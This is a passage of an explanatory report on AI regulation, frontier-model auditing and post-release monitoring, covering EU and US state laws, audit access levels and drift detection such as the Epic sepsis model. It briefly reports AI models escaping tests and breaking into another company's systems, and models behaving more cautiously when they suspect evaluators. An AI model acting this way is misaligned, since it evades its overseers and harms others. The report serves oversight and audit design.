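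The Act does not set a minimum level of monitorability or forbid designs that make a model's reasoning unreadable. But a provider that has to reduce the risk of losing control of a model can hardly ignore a decline in its ability to see what the model is doing. The AI Office can also demand the documents that would contain OpenAI's unpublished limit on further decline in monitorability.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

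The companies have a serious legal defence because both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the central question as whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc also reports an argument that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

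The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a stolen password does the same harm whether or not the model that stole it is for sale, but the companies' reading may be closer to the wording of the exemption. A court would have to decide. If the companies won, the Act would place few requirements on a model during the months when its developer knows least about it.

### Three American state laws

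California, New York and Illinois have narrower laws. They apply to developers of the most capable models, and not, for example, to a company that sells credit scores. They focus on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model. They must notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

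New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and follows a similar model, but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. California and New York rely instead on what companies publish and report.

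A shorter reporting deadline helps only if an event counts as an incident. Under California's definition, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside the definition, unless it had also deceived its developer to get round safeguards in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Companies might therefore not have to report the kind of near miss that regulators could learn the most from.

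The state fines are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of a year's sales, while the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion. The state laws must therefore work mainly through publicity. A developer that ignores its published framework breaks the law, which makes it easier for employees, journalists and investors to hold the company to its commitments.

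In November 2026, Amodei proposed going further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under the proposal, governments could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These last two measures would apply before a model is released, whereas the state laws mostly require companies to describe and report what they do.

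### Voluntary management frameworks

Two voluntary frameworks help organisations build the internal procedures they need to comply with the law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of them, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. It has four functions: govern (assigning responsibility), map (establishing where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (assessing the risks) and manage (deciding how to respond to the results). A bank could use the framework for a customer-service chatbot that no law classes as high-risk.

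ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, staff training, internal audits and corrections. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows an outside body to certify that an organisation complies. The certificate can help buyers screen suppliers, but it covers the organisation's procedures rather than the safety of any one model, and a company that follows excellent procedures could still approve a bad model. The certificate also does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

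These frameworks can still affect developers' legal obligations. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so a developer that ignored both would at least have to explain that publicly.

### Why a general agent strains the rules

Much of the AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose. The legal definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's text, is the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a general agent could list hundreds of uses or none.

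The first difficulty is deciding whether the agent is high-risk. Suppose a developer sells an office agent and prohibits customers from using it for recruitment. If an employer uses it to rank job applicants anyway, the employer has changed the agent's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then manage the risks of a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the 2026 amendment, the original provider would normally have to give the new provider technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. It owes none of this under that provision if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale therefore moves much of the burden to the employer, the party least able to carry it, although the employer might still obtain some information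 under other provisions, such as the requirement for a written agreement with suppliers of AI models.

Article 9 also requires testing against thresholds suited to the intended purpose, and no one can write a suitable threshold for every task an office agent might do. The rules on changes are awkward too. A change is a "substantial modification" if it alters the purpose, or if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance. Connecting an agent to a payroll system could qualify. A provider could avoid this by describing the original purpose so broadly that almost any change would count as foreseen, but its original tests would then provide little evidence about any particular use.

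Other requirements suit agents better. An operator can log an agent's actions, stop it and report the harm it does without knowing its purpose in advance. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk fit human-level AI best because they apply to the model rather than to one use. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, with power to inspect premises and order access. The AI Office could therefore examine both OpenAI's model and OpenAI's agent. If a start-up builds its own agent on the same model, a national authority will usually supervise the agent while the AI Office supervises the model, although a fault may well lie in how the agent and the model interact.

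Lawmakers could attach duties to what an agent can do as well as to what its provider intends. The law could require separate tests and logs for each permission, such as spending money, changing records or contacting outsiders. An operator knows which permissions it has granted, even when it cannot predict every task the agent will perform.

### Whether the rules demand too much

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates and makes excessive demands on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. She is right that the central duties are due to return in December 2027 almost unchanged, but the amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, moves machinery to its own sector's rules and allows exemptions where other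 EU product laws give equal protection.

Whether the duties are excessive depends on who bears them. Banks have had to validate and monitor their models for years, and the Act lets them build its monitoring requirements into existing procedures. The duties are harder to justify for a ten-person company with a CV-sorting tool, which must work out what level of accuracy is appropriate without finished standards. That is a good reason to finish the standards and give small firms ready-made tests, but a weaker reason to drop the duties, because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whatever the company's size.

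David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a different objection to Amodei's November proposals, according to Axios. He called them "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford evaluators and risk assessments that a new competitor could not. But a rule limited to frontier laboratories would exempt most small companies, and a compulsory wait would hurt the leaders most, since their rivals could use the time to catch up. Legislators can judge the proposals on their content, and can guard against capture by setting the thresholds themselves and raising them as computing becomes cheaper.

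### Whether the rules check too little

Civil-society groups have the opposite complaint. Uuk describes an open letter to the European Council in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, such as computing use and evaluation results. They also want the AI Office to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament.

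One reply is that tax systems also rely on self-declaration, backed by inspections and penalties. How well this works depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover could avoid a delay costing €100 million by misreporting a test. The maximum fine is €900 million, so if money were its only concern, misreporting would pay unless the chance of detection and a full fine exceeded

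100 / 900 ≈ 11%

The AI Office can reach that level only if it has enough specialists to repeat a fair number of tests. The amended Act provides for adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

Verification would still leave a gap, because a developer can choose an easy test and report every result honestly. Martino Lena observes that providers partly decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would not prescribe them but would let regulators see when two companies had applied different standards to the same risk. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where officials could watch developers make these choices.

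At least for frontier models, the letter's criticism is stronger than the complaint about excessive rules, because the most important evidence about these models often comes from tests that only the developer has run.

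## Outside audits and public disclosure

In an outside audit, a developer's evidence is examined by someone with less to gain from a favourable result. Publishing the evidence would let anyone check it, but developers have good reasons to keep some of it secret. For instance, a detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon might help somebody build one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how audits of the leading developers could work. The proposal comes largely from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works. Auditors would verify what a company says about its safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against a standard. Both tasks require information that the public cannot see.

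### What an audit consists of

Suppose a developer says that its monitor reads every action taken by the agents working inside the company and blocks 95% of the dangerous actions. An auditor has to check these two claims separately. The first is about coverage, which the auditor can check only with a complete list of the agents the company runs. The second is about accuracy, which the auditor can test by planting dangerous actions.

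The auditor also needs a standard for deciding what counts as dangerous and whether 95% is enough. Brundage and colleagues note that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI, so auditors have to draw on laws, general standards and the company's own policies. If a company defines "dangerous" itself, it can pass by leaving out the attacks its monitor misses. The proposal therefore lets auditors choose their own measures and widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

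To keep the audit independent, the lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and the fee should not depend on the findings. In the final report, the auditor should state what they examined, what they left out and why, and how much confidence the conclusions deserve. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted version.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead. A developer may run a well-controlled public chatbot alongside an internal research model with far wider permissions. Even a flawless audit of OpenAI's released products would have missed the model that broke into Hugging Face.

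### What each kind of access can test

The table ranks access from shallowest to deepest, based on the categories in Brundage and colleagues. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| Access | What the auditor can use | A claim the auditor can test | A claim that stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product that any customer gets | The released model refuses a certain kind of request | The model lacks the ability to help, since a refusal can hide it |
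| Deeper model access | Several versions of the model, its full written reasoning, versions without safeguards, and sometimes its weights and activations | The model lacks a dangerous ability even with its safeguards off | The company uses this version, with these safeguards, everywhere |
| Internal documents | Test logs, incident reports and records of decisions | The company reported its test results fairly and followed its release procedure | Nothing important happened off the record |
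| Staff | Interviews with people in several teams | Employees follow the written policy in practice | Nobody is concealing a problem |

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most in an audit. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can do no more than an auditor with no documents. For instance, the records of a release decision might show that a safety team approved it, but only the team could tell the auditor that it had one afternoon to read the results.

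At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Axios reports that pre-release testers often share a single connection and that the company caps their use of it. If the cap allows 1,000 independent runs a day and testers see no failures in three days, they can conclude with 95% confidence, using the 3/n limit from the invoice example, only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Three weeks without a failure would lower that limit to 1 in 7,000.

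### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to enforce mandatory bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

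impact ratio = share of the group selected / share of the most-selected group selected

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 still complies.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits in the autumn of 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Even among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, they found only 14 reports. The sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of work.

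The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Two employers using the same software could reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

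The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That could be a rational choice, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the published ratios match what one would expect if they were.

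The law also gives little guidance on how to conduct an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law leaves auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually don't see the software's inner workings or training data.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law up to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. The agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in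 the same documents. The agency also did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommended changes.

Legislators could avoid some of these failures with frontier developers. Because there are few, a law can identify them by revenue, as the Illinois audit mandate does, and regulators would know whose report was missing. Judging the audits would be harder. The city's agency overlooked problems in reports that consist mainly of simple ratios, and far fewer people can tell whether an auditor tested a frontier model properly. The law would also need to set a standard that a developer can fail.

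### What companies disclose

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models still comes from voluntary disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal how much computing power they used to train their main model. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

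Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. They published many more test results, but no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a buyer cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

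The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop probably exaggerates the decline because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and added companies, including the low-scoring xAI. Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

The index measures openness rather than safety, so a developer could score well by honestly describing weak safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, tries to rate safety directly in its AI Safety Index. Its staff gather public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, no company received better than a C+.

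The panel cannot inspect laboratories to check whether employees follow the documents, and a poor grade may result from secrecy as much as from bad practice. The institute also has a stake in the results because it campaigns, although the outside panel reduces this problem. A bank choosing between two developers could use the grades to decide what to ask them, but a company-wide grade is very weak evidence of whether a particular model is safe to handle payments.

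### Levels of assurance

A report that an auditor "found no evidence" of a problem means little unless readers know how thoroughly the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, with limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
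| 2 | Months of testing, with internal records and interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

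At level 1, the auditor relies largely on the company's statements for anything outside the tests. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, level 3 was at best very difficult and level 4 was infeasible. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would assume the other might cheat.

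The main benefit of the levels is that buyers and regulators would know what an auditor accepted without checking. But a level describes the amount of work, and a careless auditor can spend months on the wrong questions. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard had professional auditors while committing fraud.

Cost should not be the main obstacle for large developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the New York and California laws, a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue. A start-up with $10 million would pay 10%, which is a good reason to exempt small companies unless their models are unusually dangerous. Individual tests can also cost more than estimated. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic test of hacking ability would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty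 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, more than the estimate for an entire level 1 audit.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. Apollo Research made a similar case that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argues that tests of a finished model come late and reveal little about the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but OpenAI's failure to monitor the model behind the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument.

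Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Two sets of reviews published within three weeks of each other show how much the terms of access matter. The earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither.

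For the later reviews, METR saw extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence that METR remained independent despite working closely with the company.

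The deeper access produced a report that outsiders can check less easily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR's judgment. That is harder because, by METR's own account, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

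Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that decisions about redaction would be political and commercial rather than technical. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but nobody outside the company can confirm this from a redacted page. A government body or a second auditor could read the full version and state publicly whether the redactions were justified. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at level 3, an oversight body receive unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself.

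Auditors may also grow too close to the company. Edwards called the embedded arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff every Friday will find it hard to criticise them. Companies could limit this risk by rotating evaluators and barring them from taking jobs at the company for a period afterwards. Outside evaluators would not be fully independent either. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, outside testers "have to stay on their good side". A legal right to access would help both embedded and outside evaluators.

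Internal access also partly helps evaluators deal with models that behave differently for different people. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees, even on the same tasks. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mention in their reasoning that they have recognised the person. An auditor who introduces themselves to a model may therefore see unusually careful behaviour. An embedded evaluator can instead read records of ordinary work in which the model had no reason to suspect an audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, cautions that such samples do not help anyone anticipate problems that have not yet occurred, so evaluators still need deliberate tests.

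### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on one client's fees has a reason to be lenient. Rules in other industries often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. A specialist firm that audited five frontier developers for equal fees would get 20% from each, so it would exceed these limits even with an unusually broad set of clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of work.

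The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a law requiring large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The evaluator's fee would be a financial tie, and a company choosing its own evaluator could pick the most lenient one. Anthropic's proposal therefore includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a separate body accredit evaluators and fund their work. If developers paid into that body's fund under a fixed formula, evaluators would not lose income by reporting problems.

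Qualified auditors would still be scarce even if audits were independently funded. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. Many people with these skills own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let them contribute to an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but would not let anyone lead an audit of a company whose shares they hold directly. This compromise is reasonable while experts are scarce, provided the lead auditor knows enough to notice a biased contribution.

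The scarcity of qualified auditors also makes the choice of what to audit more important. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public. An evaluator who spends a year checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack will learn nothing about whether it treats job applicants fairly, but the developer could still advertise the audit to employers. A body that assigned auditors could require each report to list the uses the audit did not cover. It could also send the few qualified teams to the most dangerous models, whereas under voluntary arrangements they go to the companies most willing to let them in.

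## Detecting drift and falling quality after release

An audit report describes a system as it was when the auditors examined it. Within weeks the system may have different users or a different model, and the facts it deals with may have changed. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan for this reason, but they still have to work out how to tell whether a system has become worse.

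### Three kinds of change

A credit model can go wrong after release because the applicants change. If the lender starts advertising to students, it will receive applications unlike those in the model's training data. This change is called input drift. In concept drift, the applicants look the same but the right answers change, for example when interest rates rise and people with the same incomes and debts default more often. The system can also change, when somebody retrains the model or alters a program that supplies its data.

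These changes call for different remedies. A lender can reverse a bad update within the hour. After concept drift, the lender has no good version to restore and needs fresh repayment records to train a new one. Input drift may need no remedy if the model handles the new applicants as well as the old ones. In medicine, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* attributes drift to ordinary events such as ageing populations, new treatments and new ways of recording data. It concludes that every prediction model eventually goes out of date.

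Changes to the system are harder to track with language models. Their output depends on prompts and retrieved documents as well as the model, so their behaviour can change while the model stays the same (Morgan, 2026). A company that logs only the model's version number would miss an edit to the model's standing instructions.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts past applicants into bands, by income for instance, does the same with recent applicants, and calculates

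PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of past applicants in band i and aᵢ is the share of recent ones. The two factors always have the same sign, so every band that grows or shrinks adds to the total. Suppose the low, middle and high income bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants when the lender validated its model, and now hold 30%, 30% and 40%:

low: (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.102

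middle: (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3 / 0.3) = 0

high: (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.139

The index is about 0.24. Analysts conventionally treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a reason to act, so this lender would narrowly avoid an investigation even though its share of high earners has doubled.

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. Merging the middle and high bands lowers the index for the same applicants to 0.17. Small samples can raise the index by chance, and with ten bands and 100 recent applicants it averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed. Because the index covers one input at a time, it would miss a month in which incomes and debts were each spread as usual but the largest debts had moved to the lowest earners.

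A more serious limit is that the index doesn't measure whether the model is right. Suppose 10% of low earners default, 5% of middle earners and 2% of high earners. The shift in the example would lower the overall default rate from 6.9% to 5.3%, so the index would be close to its alarm threshold even though the lender had become safer. If instead the mix of applicants stayed the same and a recession doubled every default rate, the overall rate would rise to 13.8% and the index would be zero.

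### When the right answers come late or never

To detect concept drift, an operator has to compare the system's outputs with the correct answers, which can take a long time to arrive. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning. A hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could check how well the scores predict survival to day five and learn of a problem weeks sooner. This works only while the two outcomes stay correlated. A new treatment that postponed deaths from the first week to the third would make the five-day figure misleading.

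A model can appear less accurate than it is when doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) analyses models that warn doctors about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 50 of the others would deteriorate, so half of the alerts are right and the model catches two thirds of the cases. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent 60 of those 100 deteriorations, the hospital's records will show only 40 among the flagged patients. The alerts will then appear to be right 20% of the time and to catch 40 of 90 cases, or 44%. A hospital that relied on these figures alone might switch off a model that was helping doctors prevent deterioration.

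Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating the model's effect on the share of all patients who deteriorate, which they call CE:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − CE / share of patients flagged

In the example, the model lowers the rate of deterioration from 15% to 9%, so CE is −0.06 and the corrected figure is 0.20 + 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.50. But the hospital never observes the 15%, so it has to estimate CE from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it. It cannot test whether it has accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome. Ansari and colleagues have shown that the correction works in simulations. A more direct method is to hide the model's output for a random group of patients, but that becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model.

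Greater autonomy removes another source of right answers for checking an AI. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that would clear normal X-rays in the UK without a radiologist. While radiologists still read every image, a hospital can compare their reports with the AI's at little extra cost. Once the AI reports alone, the hospital loses that comparison, so the paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the AI has cleared. If the AI wrongly clears one image in 500, they would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The same problem will arise wherever AI takes over work from people, because their work was also the standard for checking the system, and the operator will have to keep paying people to duplicate some of the AI's work.

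### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a widely used model performing badly is one that predicts sepsis in American hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

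Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospitals, and found an AUC of 0.63.

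Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time, so doctors had often acted without its help. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

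University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation for the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not call its analysis wrong.

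The model may have been just as weak on its first day, so these results don't show drift. If it was, a hospital that watched only for changes since launch would have seen nothing unusual. Drift measures compare a system with its own past, so they are useful only if somebody has first checked that the system works at that site.

The same model was later a clear case of changing inputs. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

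The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. But a stability index calculated from the shares of patients with and without an alert would have reached only about 0.1, far below the level that usually prompts action, so the nurses' complaints were a better signal than the index.

### Hospital monitoring since 2021

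In 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the original at every site. The table shows how much its performance still varied. The last two columns give the results if each system sets its alert level so that the model catches 60% of cases.

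| Health system | AUC | Alert level needed (0 to 100) | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert level, it would have missed many more cases. The 60% also excludes patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

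The four systems kept the old model running in the background so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. Other operators could do the same whenever they update a system. But replacing a weak model can take much longer than testing it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

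Many US hospitals now report monitoring their predictive AI. According to ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of these hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias and 79% monitored them after introduction. But ONC found that fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models, so a hospital could count as monitoring without checking its sepsis model, for example.

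*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that American oversight makes too little use of continuous surveillance. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025. It has also asked the public for advice on how to measure such devices' performance in real use.

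The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has published one of the few detailed accounts of routine monitoring. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team uses standard statistical tests to compare new scans and patients with earlier ones. It also plots weekly counts on control charts, which raise an alert when a count leaves its usual range.

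Simple counts uncovered several of the faults. The weekly runs of one brain-imaging algorithm fell to zero because somebody had changed the description of a type of scan, and the software no longer sent those scans to it. A second algorithm stopped running after a change to the technical infrastructure. An unexpected peak in another count came from a new user who was approving results from the wrong algorithm. No accuracy measure would have caught the first two faults, because the algorithms were producing no results to check.

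The Mayo team can also check quality during routine work. Specialists correct the outlines that three of the algorithms draw around organs or blood vessels, and the team can compare each corrected outline with the original. For most of the algorithms, though, the team relies on staff to report errors.

A hospital that monitors many figures also has to decide how wide the usual range should be. If it checks 100 figures every week, and each has a 5% chance of falling outside its range when nothing is wrong, staff would investigate about 260 false alarms a year. Setting the limits three standard deviations either side of the average, as is traditional in manufacturing, would reduce that to about 14, but staff would take longer to detect small problems.

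### Monitoring a language model

A sepsis model receives the same kinds of measurements for every patient, but people can type anything into a language model, so an analyst has no fixed list of inputs to sort into bands. Operators can track the length, language and topics of requests, but a change in topics does not show whether the answers have worsened.

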